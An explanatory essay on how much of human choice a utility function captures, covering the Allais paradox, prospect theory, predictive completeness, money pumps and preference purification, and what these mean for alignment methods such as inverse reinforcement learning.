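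A decoy's effect causes representation error because a fixed score for each option can't reproduce it, whether or not the decoy gives shoppers useful information. In the 1982 experiment, one car's share rose from 44% to 66% when a decoy was added. Ignoring the few people who took the decoy, the log-odds of choosing that car over the other were −0.24 without the decoy and 0.66 with it. If each menu contributes the same number of choices, the best single gap in scores predicts 55% on both menus, which is wrong by 11 points each time and puts the wrong car first on the menu without the decoy.

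Giving each option a separate score on every menu would solve the problem, but it would compress behavior very little. Ten dishes need only ten scores if the menu doesn't matter, but 5,110 if it does, one for each dish on each possible menu of two or more dishes. Using different scores for choosing and pricing, or for each wording of the question, would multiply that number.

A utility function can still describe one fixed situation. If a canteen always serves the same three dishes and always asks the same question, one score per dish can exactly match the share of diners who choose each dish, even if one of the dishes is a decoy. The errors appear when someone uses those scores to predict choices from a different menu, or treats scores fitted to choices as prices.

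## How much of people's choices does the best utility function capture?

The loss depends on the kind of utility function. An ordinary utility function can assign any number to each gamble, but an expected utility function must calculate that number from the utilities and probabilities of the gamble's prizes. An expected utility function can therefore fail to fit choices that an ordinary one would fit perfectly.

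### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known failure of expected utility in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes (Allais used francs):

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Gamble 3 | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
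| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, but gamble 4 over gamble 3. The two gambles in each pair pay the same on tickets 1–89, so by the independence axiom those tickets shouldn't affect the choice. On the other 11 tickets, gamble 1 pays the same as gamble 3, and gamble 2 pays the same as gamble 4. Someone who chooses gamble 1 should therefore choose gamble 3.

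The contradiction also appears in the utilities. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, taking gamble 1 over gamble 2 requires

u($1 million) > 0.89 u($1 million) + 0.10 u($5 million)

which simplifies to 0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million). Taking gamble 4 over gamble 3 requires exactly the reverse, so no utilities for the prizes can produce both choices.

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people about a version with smaller, hypothetical prizes. Given a choice between a certain 2,400 Israeli pounds and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the certain amount. Kahneman and Tversky then removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, which left a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Only 17% took the 34% chance of 2,400.

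The gap in expected utility between the two options is the same in both questions. If choice rates depend only on that gap, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted rate must also be the same. The best single prediction for 82% and 17% is about 50%, so the best expected utility function predicts this pair of choices no better than a coin flip. But Allais designed the problem to make the theory fail, so the result doesn't show how well expected utility predicts choices between gambles in general.

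### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain such choices. In this theory, losses affect people more strongly than gains do, and unlikely events seem more probable to them than they are (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*). People may also judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they already have.

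The Allais paradox depends on how people treat probabilities. In prospect theory, a probability p counts as a decision weight w(p), and one common formula for it is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

When γ and δ are both 1, the weights equal the probabilities. A γ below 1 bends the curve, so that small probabilities count for more and large ones for less. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1:

| Probability | 1% | 10% | 11% | 50% | 99% |
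|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Suppose $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million has a value of 1.2. In gamble 2, the 10% chance of $5 million gets a weight of 0.25. The chance of winning at least $1 million is 99%, with a weight of 0.91, so the $1 million prize gets the remaining 0.66. The gamble is worth 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.66 = 0.96, which is less than the certain million. Gamble 3 is worth 0.26 and gamble 4 is worth 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so a person with these weights makes both common choices. The weight falls by 0.09 when the chance of winning drops from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.01 when it drops from 11% to 10%.

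Prospect theory still gives each gamble one number, as long as the reference point stays fixed. Someone who followed it exactly would have a utility function over gambles, although not an expected utility function.

### What share of the predictable variation does a model capture?

People disagree about what a gamble is worth, so any formula that makes one prediction for everybody will have errors. A large error could come from a bad formula or from a varied group of people. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, separate the two with a measure they call completeness. "Predictive completeness" is clearer here, because completeness is also the name of the axiom that people can compare any two options. The formula is

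predictive completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple guess, and the irreducible error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information. A model scores 0% if it predicts no better than the simple guess and 100% if it predicts as well as possible with that information.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich priced 50 gambles, each with two possible outcomes. The students stated the lowest certain payment they would prefer to each gamble. The naive guess was the gamble's average payout. The best possible prediction was the average price students gave for it. The researchers estimated that average from nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. With about 179 answers per gamble, the averages are fairly precise.

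The expected utility figure below comes from an earlier version of the work, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Predictive completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Average price for each gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Even the best possible prediction leaves 63% of the naive error. Prospect theory removes nearly all of the error that a model of these gambles could remove, though its error of 68.43 might look high on its own.

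The 11% figure may be inaccurate because the formula printed in the 2019 version contains an error. It predicts a gamble's average utility, when it should predict the amount of money that has that utility. If the calculation used the same formula, expected utility may have scored too low.

The last row of the table has one number per gamble, so it is a utility function. The best utility function therefore scores 100% in this experiment by construction. The lower scores measure what is lost by computing the numbers from a particular formula. Because the students priced one gamble at a time, the experiment could not detect circular choices or any effect of the other options on a choice.

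A model's completeness also depends on what information it can use. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the irreducible error fell to 55.45, though on a somewhat different test. Some of what had looked like noise came from stable differences between people. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, was 96% complete.

### Would the model have fitted anything?

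A flexible formula can fit people's choices well even if it is wrong. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure a model's flexibility by fitting it to 1,000 randomly generated sets of prices for the 25 gambles in the Zurich experiment that involved only gains. Each price had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble that was better than another in every respect had to get a higher price. A model's restrictiveness is its average error on these random prices, divided by the average error of predicting the average payout. A model that fits all the random prices perfectly scores 0, and one that fits them no better than the average payout does scores 1.

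Prospect theory scored 0.28, meaning it removed 72% of the error even when the prices were random. For the real prices, it removed 95% of the removable error. Much of its success on two-outcome gambles therefore comes from its flexibility. Fudenberg and Liang had earlier reported similar results in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, with 91% of the removable error removed and a score of 0.25.

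A rival theory called disappointment aversion was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27% complete. Expected utility is that theory without its disappointment parameter, and adding the parameter barely improved the fit, so expected utility must be slightly less than 27% complete on these gambles. Together with the 11% from the larger set, this suggests that expected utility captures roughly a tenth to a quarter of what a model could predict, at least when utility is a simple power of the amount of money.

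The parameter γ, which bends the weighting curve, greatly improved prospect theory's predictions while making the theory only slightly more flexible. The parameter δ added much more flexibility but improved predictions only slightly. Most of what expected utility misses in these prices therefore seems to come from how people treat probabilities.

Prospect theory is harder to fit to random data when gambles are more complicated. Its restrictiveness, which measures this difficulty, rose to 0.57 for a set of three-outcome gambles and 0.83 for a set of six-outcome gambles. A good fit to people's choices among these more complicated gambles would therefore be stronger evidence for the theory.

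### Predicting choices between gambles

To measure how much is lost when each gamble is reduced to a single number, researchers need people to choose between gambles. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) ran a contest to predict how often people would choose each gamble in a pair. They later compared several models on 48 new pairs where people had received no feedback about earlier choices.

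Prospect theory with added randomness had a mean squared error of 0.0198, so its predicted choice rates were typically off by about 14 percentage points. Without randomness, it can only predict that everyone or no one will choose a gamble, and its typical error was 37 points. A model called BEAST, which combines average payouts with simulated outcomes and accounts for how likely a person is to regret the choice, was typically off by 10 points. Since regret depends on what the other gamble would have paid, BEAST doesn't give each gamble a fixed value.

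Plonsky and colleagues also expressed each model's error as the number of people someone would have to watch choose to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. That number is about seven for prospect theory and about 15 for BEAST.

The contest had only 270 pairs of gambles in all. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, introduced a much larger dataset, now known as choices13k, with more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 pairs. In 2021, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analyzed 9,831 of those pairs. They trained neural networks on about 9,000 pairs and tested them on the rest, relaxing one assumption at a time:

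1. The expected utility network could learn any utility curve for money, but had to weight each outcome by its actual probability. It correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose in 81.4% of pairs.
2. The prospect theory network could also learn any weighting curve for probabilities, and reached 82.3%.
3. The third network could give each gamble any number, as long as that number didn't depend on the other gamble. It had a lower squared error than the prospect theory network, and this gain was larger than the gain from step 1 to step 2.
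4. The last network could use everything about both gambles at once. This brought the largest improvement of all, and accuracy reached 84.8%.

The third network is the best utility function over gambles that the researchers could find. If it predicts majority choices at least as well as the prospect theory network, requiring one number per gamble lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. That figure understates the loss in predicting choice rates, because a prediction of 51% counts as correct even if 90% of people choose the gamble.

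Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that blends two utility curves and two weighting curves differently depending on the pair of gambles. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model predicts a fixed choice rate. The model was 84.2% accurate. When they adjusted it to individual participants, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. A small set of utility functions, with a rule for when to use each, therefore did nearly as well as the unrestricted network.

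Some of the improvement may come from careless answers. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found that choices13k participants were unusually close to an even split when one gamble was clearly better than the other. They attribute this to extra noise in people's decisions, and a model with such noise supported their explanation. Expected utility fell furthest behind the unrestricted network on pairs of gambles that included these. If participants sometimes clicked at random, a network that learned to expect this would appear to have discovered something about preferences. Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 other pairs, but the new participants may have been equally careless.

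### Can a better predictor reduce the noise?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In tests on people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialized models that psychologists had built for each task (average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44 and 0.56).

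These averages include memory tests and learning tasks as well as gambles, so they don't isolate how much is lost by using a utility function. Centaur's input also included everything the person had done earlier in the session, while the specialized models used one set of parameters for everybody. Part of Centaur's lead therefore comes from adapting to the individual, which a separate utility function for each person could also do.

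On choices13k, Centaur predicted better than the estimated limit for any model. The estimate assumed that predictions would be based only on the question, but Centaur could also use the person's earlier answers. Predictive completeness has the same limitation, because its irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of information. A model that is 92% complete today could score much lower once researchers record something new about the people or the questions.

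### Spending money

When people buy goods at changing prices, their purchases reveal preferences without anyone offering them pairs of options. Suppose Marta has $12 a week for rice and beans, and buys these amounts:

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Marta buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 rice, 5 beans |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 rice, 2 beans |

In the first week, the second week's basket would have cost her $9, leaving her $3 for more food, so she apparently prefers the first basket. But in the second week, the first basket would also have cost $9, so she apparently prefers the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of food can explain both purchases.

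Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that circles like this are the only obstacle. If a finite list of purchases has no circle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one, then some utility function explains every purchase. Afriat's proof constructs the function by finding a utility U and a positive value of an extra dollar, λ, for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases i and j

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at prices i − cost of basket i at prices i)

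Each purchase then puts an upper limit on the utility of any other basket, and the constructed function gives every basket the lowest of those limits. This function is continuous, and extra amounts of a good never add more utility than earlier ones did. So if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, one with both properties fits too, and purchase data can't refute either property separately.

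Afriat's efficiency index measures how far a set of purchases is from fitting a single utility function. Each budget is reduced to a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and a basket counts as rejected only if it cost no more than the reduced budget. The index is the largest e, up to 1, that removes every contradiction. Marta spent $12 each time, and each basket she rejected cost $9. At e = 0.75 her reduced budget is $9, so neither rejected basket is strictly cheaper than it and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.75. One interpretation is that she wasted up to a quarter of her money by failing to follow a single utility function.

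Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index for 1,182 adults in a Dutch household panel. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide a budget between two accounts with different prices, each with a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

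The index depends on a person's worst contradictions, so one serious slip can lower it however consistent the other 24 decisions are. A score of 0.88 therefore doesn't mean that a utility function captured 88% of the decisions. A perfect score doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Someone who always put everything into the first account would score 1, even though the second account sometimes offered more money for the same price and the same chance. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the index.

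Some budgets also make the test easy to pass. If one of Marta's budgets had let her buy everything the other did and more, her two purchases could not have contradicted each other. Even with the crossing budgets above, a contradiction requires her to buy fewer than four units of rice in the first week and fewer than four units of beans in the second. Someone who picked a random point on each budget line would meet each condition a third of the time and both a ninth of the time, so random choices would pass this test 89% of the time.

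The test is harder to pass when it has more questions and the budgets cross often. Researchers also compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random. Fudenberg and colleagues describe restrictiveness as a related technique that works for a wider range of models.

### Splitting the log-odds

Repeated choices between pairs can be split exactly into a part that scores can explain and a part that they can't. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 0.5 for A over C. People then choose A over B and B over C about 73% of the time each, and A over C about 62% of the time. The majority choices form the ranking A, B, C.

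Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A over C should be 1 + 1 = 2 rather than 0.5, so no scores fit exactly. The least-squares scores minimize the total squared error in the log-odds. Each option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other options, divided by the number of options. A gets (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5, B gets (−1 + 1)/3 = 0, and C gets (−0.5 − 1)/3 = −0.5.

| | Actual log-odds | Explained by scores | Left over |
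|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over A | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The leftover part is a cycle, with A favored over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. Mathematicians call this split a Hodge decomposition, and the sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the original log-odds. Here the total is 2.25, of which the scores account for 1.5 and the cycle for 0.75. The scores therefore leave out a third of the total, even though they rank all three options correctly.

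The loss in prediction is about the same size. These scores also maximize the probability of the choices under the Bradley–Terry model. By that measure, their predictive completeness is 68%, with a coin flip as the baseline.

For any three options, the circular part is the square of the log-odds summed around the triple, divided by 3. Suppose again that people choose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each. The share lost depends on the third rate:

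| A over C | Majority choices form a ranking | Squared log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | 92% |
| 60% | yes | 35% |
| 75% | yes | 4% |
| 84.5% | yes | 0% |

A large circular part doesn't mean anyone has circular preferences. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The best utility function fails to capture about a third of the squared log-odds, even though the majority preferences don't form a circle.

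A single utility function can miss nearly everything about the choices of a person whose preferences are circular. For the participant in Tversky's experiment who gradually switched from the bigger prize to the better chance, the least-squares scores explain only 2% of the squared log-odds. They predict choice rates between 42% and 58% for every pair, barely better than guessing. Tversky had selected this participant for circular answers, so this is an extreme case.

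Random variation also inflates the circular part. With ten options, the scores can vary in nine independent ways and the circular part in 36, so if people flipped a coin for every answer, about 80% of the squared log-odds would look circular. With Tversky's five gambles, the figure would be 60%. Since the participant answered each question only 20 times, chance probably accounts for about a fifth of the total squared log-odds, far too little to explain a loss of 98%.

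The method fails if someone always makes the same choice, because the log-odds are infinite. Researchers can replace 100% with something like 99%, but then the share lost depends partly on the number they pick.

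## Are departures from the axioms mistakes or preferences worth keeping?

When the best-fitting utility function fails to match some of a person's choices, it may have lost something she cares about, or it may have removed her mistakes. The misfit is the same size either way, so measuring it can't show which happened.

### Paying to end up where you started

The best-known argument that circular preferences are mistakes is the money pump. Suppose Marta prefers curry to soup, soup to salad and salad to curry, and has a voucher for curry. A trader offers her a salad voucher for it, then a soup voucher for the salad one, and she accepts both trades. He then offers to return the curry voucher for the soup voucher plus ten cents. Curry is worth over ten cents more to her than soup, so she pays. She now has the voucher she started with and ten cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

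Marta can avoid this trap if she knows which offers are coming. She can predict that if she accepts the soup, she will end up paying ten cents to swap it for curry. She prefers the salad to curry minus ten cents, so she stops at the salad and pays nothing.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a set of offers that works even on someone who plans ahead. The trader announces three offers in advance and leaves as soon as Marta accepts one. She reasons backward from the last, so the table is easiest to read from the bottom:

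| Offer | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay ten cents and keep the curry | she will end up with soup | pays |
| Swap the curry for soup | she will end up with salad | would accept |
| Swap the curry for salad | she keeps the curry | would accept |

Marta pays ten cents for curry that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that she is unlikely ever to meet such a trader. He claims that preferences are irrational if they could force someone to pay for what she already has, even if they never do.

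This is a strong argument against stable circular preferences, but those are only a small part of what a utility function leaves out. Gustafsson assumes that preferences stay fixed while the trader makes his offers, so his argument doesn't apply to someone whose ranking changes from day to day. It also doesn't apply to choice rates that form a ranking but fit the Bradley–Terry curve badly. Nor does it identify which of Marta's three preferences is the mistake. Fitted scores will usually override the one she shows least consistently, which may not be the one she would give up on reflection.

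### Options a person can't compare

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose Marta has a job offer as a chef and can't compare it with a teaching job, and a few hundred dollars either way wouldn't help her decide. A recruiter lets her swap the chef job for the teaching job, and then swap back for a $100 fee. Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might make both and lose $100. But she could just as well refuse either swap, so having these preferences doesn't mean she will lose money.

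Gustafsson has a version that is meant to force it. Marta holds the chef job, and the recruiter announces four offers, which end when she accepts one:

1. Pay $100 and keep the chef job.
2. Pay $200 and keep the chef job.
3. Swap it for the teaching job.
4. Swap it for the teaching job and pay $100.

She might accept or refuse offer 4. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the teaching job minus $100, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the teaching job, so a cautious person accepts offer 3. At offer 2 she compares the chef job minus $200 with the teaching job, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the chef job minus $200, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the chef job minus $100. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $100, although she could have kept the chef job for free.

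Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that people can avoid every pump of this kind by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. If Marta has refused to pay $100 for the chef job, she won't later pay $200 for it, and if she has refused the teaching job, she won't later take it with a $100 fee. She ends up with one of the two jobs and pays nothing.

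The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose it did, by ruling out one job and leaving only another that she likes less. The job it rules out is worse than one she turned down earlier, so by transitivity the remaining job is too. Every job still available would then be worse than the one she turned down, and someone who plans ahead would not have turned it down.

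Gustafsson objects that a choice should depend only on the options still available, because anything Marta has already turned down is a sunk cost. That is good advice for someone who would otherwise pass up an option she prefers. Marta never does, because the rule only excludes an option when she does not prefer it to the alternative. Thornley's reply therefore seems to succeed. It also affects Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness, although his argument against circles does not. Thornley was responding to AI safety researchers who had cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent must maximize expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. He found that none of those theorems implies this.

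Someone who follows Thornley's rule is hard to describe with a utility function, because a fixed score for each option leaves out which options they have already turned down. For example, whether Marta will take the chef job at $100 less pay over the teaching job depends on whether she has already turned down the chef job at full pay.

### Looking for true preferences

Some people come to see their own departures as mistakes. Leonard Savage, who proposed a set of axioms for expected utility, at first made the common pair of choices in the Allais paradox, which violated them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how he became convinced of his error after restating the gambles as lotteries with numbered tickets. He switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

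Many behavioral economists would like to make such corrections for other people. They try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification." In one method, a doctor who must decide for an unconscious patient fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments, removes the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses, and calculates expected utility from what is left.

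This method can correct the Allais choices differently from Savage. Suppose again that $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 1.2. With the true probabilities, gamble 2 is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 = 1.01, slightly more than the certain million in gamble 1. Gamble 4 is worth 0.12 and gamble 3 is worth 0.11. The method therefore keeps the choice of gamble 4 and replaces gamble 1 with gamble 2. Savage instead kept gamble 1 and switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, which also satisfies the independence axiom.

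Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent," a part of the mind that has consistent preferences but can't always act on them. They point out that nobody has described the psychology of such an agent or explained where its consistency comes from. Their example is Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is. They imagine a version of him with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available fact about nutrition. This improved Joe knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning can't settle whether health or enjoyment matters more, he makes no error by taking whichever food is at the front.

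Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. They argue that if a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it and regrets each one, these attitudes are good evidence that the binges are mistakes. This is convincing when such evidence exists. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than necessary for identical electricity. But often there is no evidence to show which of two conflicting valuations is the true one, if either is. In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it.

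### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define what is better for a person directly from her choices, without searching for hidden preferences. They rank one option above another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available.

Suppose Marta chooses curry over soup, soup over salad and salad over curry, and takes curry when the canteen serves all three. She never takes soup when she could have curry, or salad when she could have soup, so curry still ranks above soup and soup above salad. But she has taken salad when curry was available and curry when salad was available, so those two dishes have no ranking between them, and the remaining rankings don't form a circle.

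This always works if the person would choose something from every menu. If the rankings formed a circle, the canteen could serve every dish in the circle at once. Whatever Marta took, a dish ranked above it would have been available, which contradicts the definition. Someone who knew only her choices from pairs could not rule out a circle, and in this example would still see one.

The proposal also deals with the mug without picking a price. If one person valued the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, it would rank above anything less than $3.12 and below anything more than $7.12, with no ranking against the amounts in between. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the choices made under each way of asking fit their own utility function, one option ranks above another exactly when every function ranks it higher. Marta's separate scores for taste and health work the same way.

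If an analyst never overrules a choice, a single contrary choice is enough to leave two options unranked. Most people vary their answers when researchers repeat a question, so applying this rule strictly to real data would leave many pairs unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude some choices, such as those a person made while confused. But the analyst then has to decide which choices count, and Infante and colleagues regard this as another form of purification.

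### Preferences made on the spot

If people form a preference only when someone asks, there may be no preference to recover. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, drew this conclusion from experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings. For example, people ranked some bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them.

An example from Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, shows how this could happen without any confusion. A voter compares candidates X and Y by five criteria on each of three issues, and considers them all equally important. Each cell names the better candidate:

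| | Foreign policy | Social policy | Schools | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Connections | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better by most criteria | Y | Y | Y | |

X wins three to two if the voter first decides who is better by each criterion, but Y wins three to nothing if she first decides who is better on each issue. Nurmi concludes that the voter has no preference between them. A pollster who asked her about each issue in turn would still get a clear answer, and one who asked about each criterion would get the opposite.

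People probably construct more of their ranking in this way when the options are close. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, nearly all the changed answers were on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. A utility function may therefore reflect people's real preferences when they strongly prefer one option, but its ranking of close options may depend on how the researcher asked.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. Marta's colleague avoids sandwiches because bread makes him ill. In the data he looks the same as someone who finds sandwiches dull, but only he might change his mind if the canteen started using different bread. On their account, people judge options by values such as health, honesty or beauty,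 and then weigh those values against each other, when they can, to suit the situation. A preference from one situation may therefore be a poor guide to what someone would prefer in another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the people affected by AI systems negotiate standards for the systems to follow in their roles, such as the standards of a good assistant. They still consider learned reward functions suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. They acknowledge that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations.

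Someone must still judge which of two answers a good assistant would give, and these judgments could be as inconsistent as preferences. People may have to make up less on the spot when asked which answer is more honest than when asked which they prefer, but that would need testing.

### Describing the options more finely

A choice can also look inconsistent because the observer has left something out. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest who sees one apple left in the bowl politely takes nothing. With two apples left, she would have taken one. She is inconsistent by the usual test, which *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, because the second apple reverses her choice between taking an apple and taking nothing.

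The contradiction disappears if taking the last apple and taking one of several count as different options. Scores of 2 for one of several apples, 1 for nothing and 0 for the last apple fit a person who takes an apple when there are several but leaves the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that choices alone can't show whether a person is consistent, because an observer also has to know something about her aims, values or norms.

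But this defense can make any behavior fit the axioms. Marta's preferences are no longer circular if "curry when the alternative is soup" and "curry when the alternative is salad" count as separate options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the extreme case of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives 1 to only that sequence and 0 to everything else fits perfectly, but it doesn't help predict what the shopper will buy next. Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that if the description of an option includes every feature of the situation, each option appears in only one decision, so we can't infer anything about one choice from another.

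Gustafsson needs to limit redescription, because otherwise Marta could escape his money pump by disliking "curry I paid for when I could have kept it." He treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. This limit is reasonable, but it means someone must decide what it is rational to care about before testing the axioms. Infante and colleagues quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who wrote that for decision theory "there are no unproblematically given 'same things.'"

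A more practical test is whether the new description predicts other choices. If the guest is being polite, we would expect her to leave the last slice of cake too, and to take the last apple when she is alone. Counting Marta's curry as two different options makes no such predictions unless there is a reason why the alternative matters to her.

### When the menu is evidence

People sometimes depart from the axioms because the menu contains information. In 1957, Luce and Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the only other dish is steak, but orders steak when the menu also lists frogs' legs. He doesn't want frogs' legs, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a cook good enough to trust with a steak.

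Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, tested whether decoys can work in a similar way. They had 302 people make 40 choices among three priced shapes, where each choice earned the area of the shape minus its price. One option was a decoy, smaller and more expensive than another option of the same shape, the target. After each choice, participants saw what all three options would have paid. For some people the target was usually the best option, and for others it usually wasn't. The researchers looked only at 12 rounds, mixed in with the rest, where for everyone the target was equally likely to be best or second best.

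People relied on the decoy more when the option it favored had been best more often. For every ten-percentage-point increase in how often that option had been best, they became about 1.3 points more likely to choose it. The pattern was the same for 306 other people given a preselected option, with an increase of about 1.6 points. Preselecting an option had no effect on average when that option had been best only as often as expected by chance.

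Learning doesn't explain the whole attraction effect. When the target had been best half the time, its fitted share was still about 54%, slightly above an even split. The task had a right answer that people could in principle work out from area and price, so the result may not apply to choices based on taste. But the same fixed formula determined everyone's earnings, so their choices depended on the decoy even though it didn't change what each option was worth to them.

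## Which alignment methods assume more structure than human choices have?

A training method that infers what people want from what they choose needs a formula linking the two. This formula determines in advance which departures from the axioms count as noise. Most formulas in use assume more structure than the evidence about people supports, though the assumption of transitivity is rarely the main problem.

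### Learning from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which is a utility function for situations and actions, from what a person does. The first versions, from 2000, looked for rewards that would make the person's behavior better than any alternative. Researchers now mostly assume that people are "noisily rational":

P(action) = e^(η × value of action) / sum of e^(η × value) over the available actions

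This is Luce's formula with an explicit parameter η for choice sharpness, so it requires the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a driver values a highway and a scenic road equally and takes each half the time. If the city opens a second highway entrance beside the first, the formula predicts she will take the highway two-thirds of the time. The inferred rewards therefore depend on whether the analyst counts the entrances as one action or two.

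The formula also treats mistakes as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes make its estimates of preferences wrong. If Marta buys a pastry every afternoon and regrets it every evening, the formula implies that she values pastries highly.

### Can a method learn goals and errors together?

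Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a method could avoid this problem by inferring a person's errors along with her goals. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner," the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Suppose an observer knows what Marta would do in every possible situation, and she always takes curry. At least three explanations fit:

- She likes curry and picks what she likes.
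- She hates curry and picks what she likes least.
- She has no preferences and takes curry regardless.

Every reward function fits her behavior when paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and outputs exactly what she does. More data can't narrow the options, since the observer already knows everything she would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, favors the wrong ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce Marta's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behavior alone. The three explanations above add very little to that length, while a realistic account of her tastes and weaknesses adds a lot. The realistic account also has an opposite of about the same length, in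 which all her rewards are reversed and her planner seeks the worst outcome. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because an eccentric one could make any explanation short.

An AI system that relied on behavior alone could do very badly. Whatever policy it followed, under some reward function it would fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

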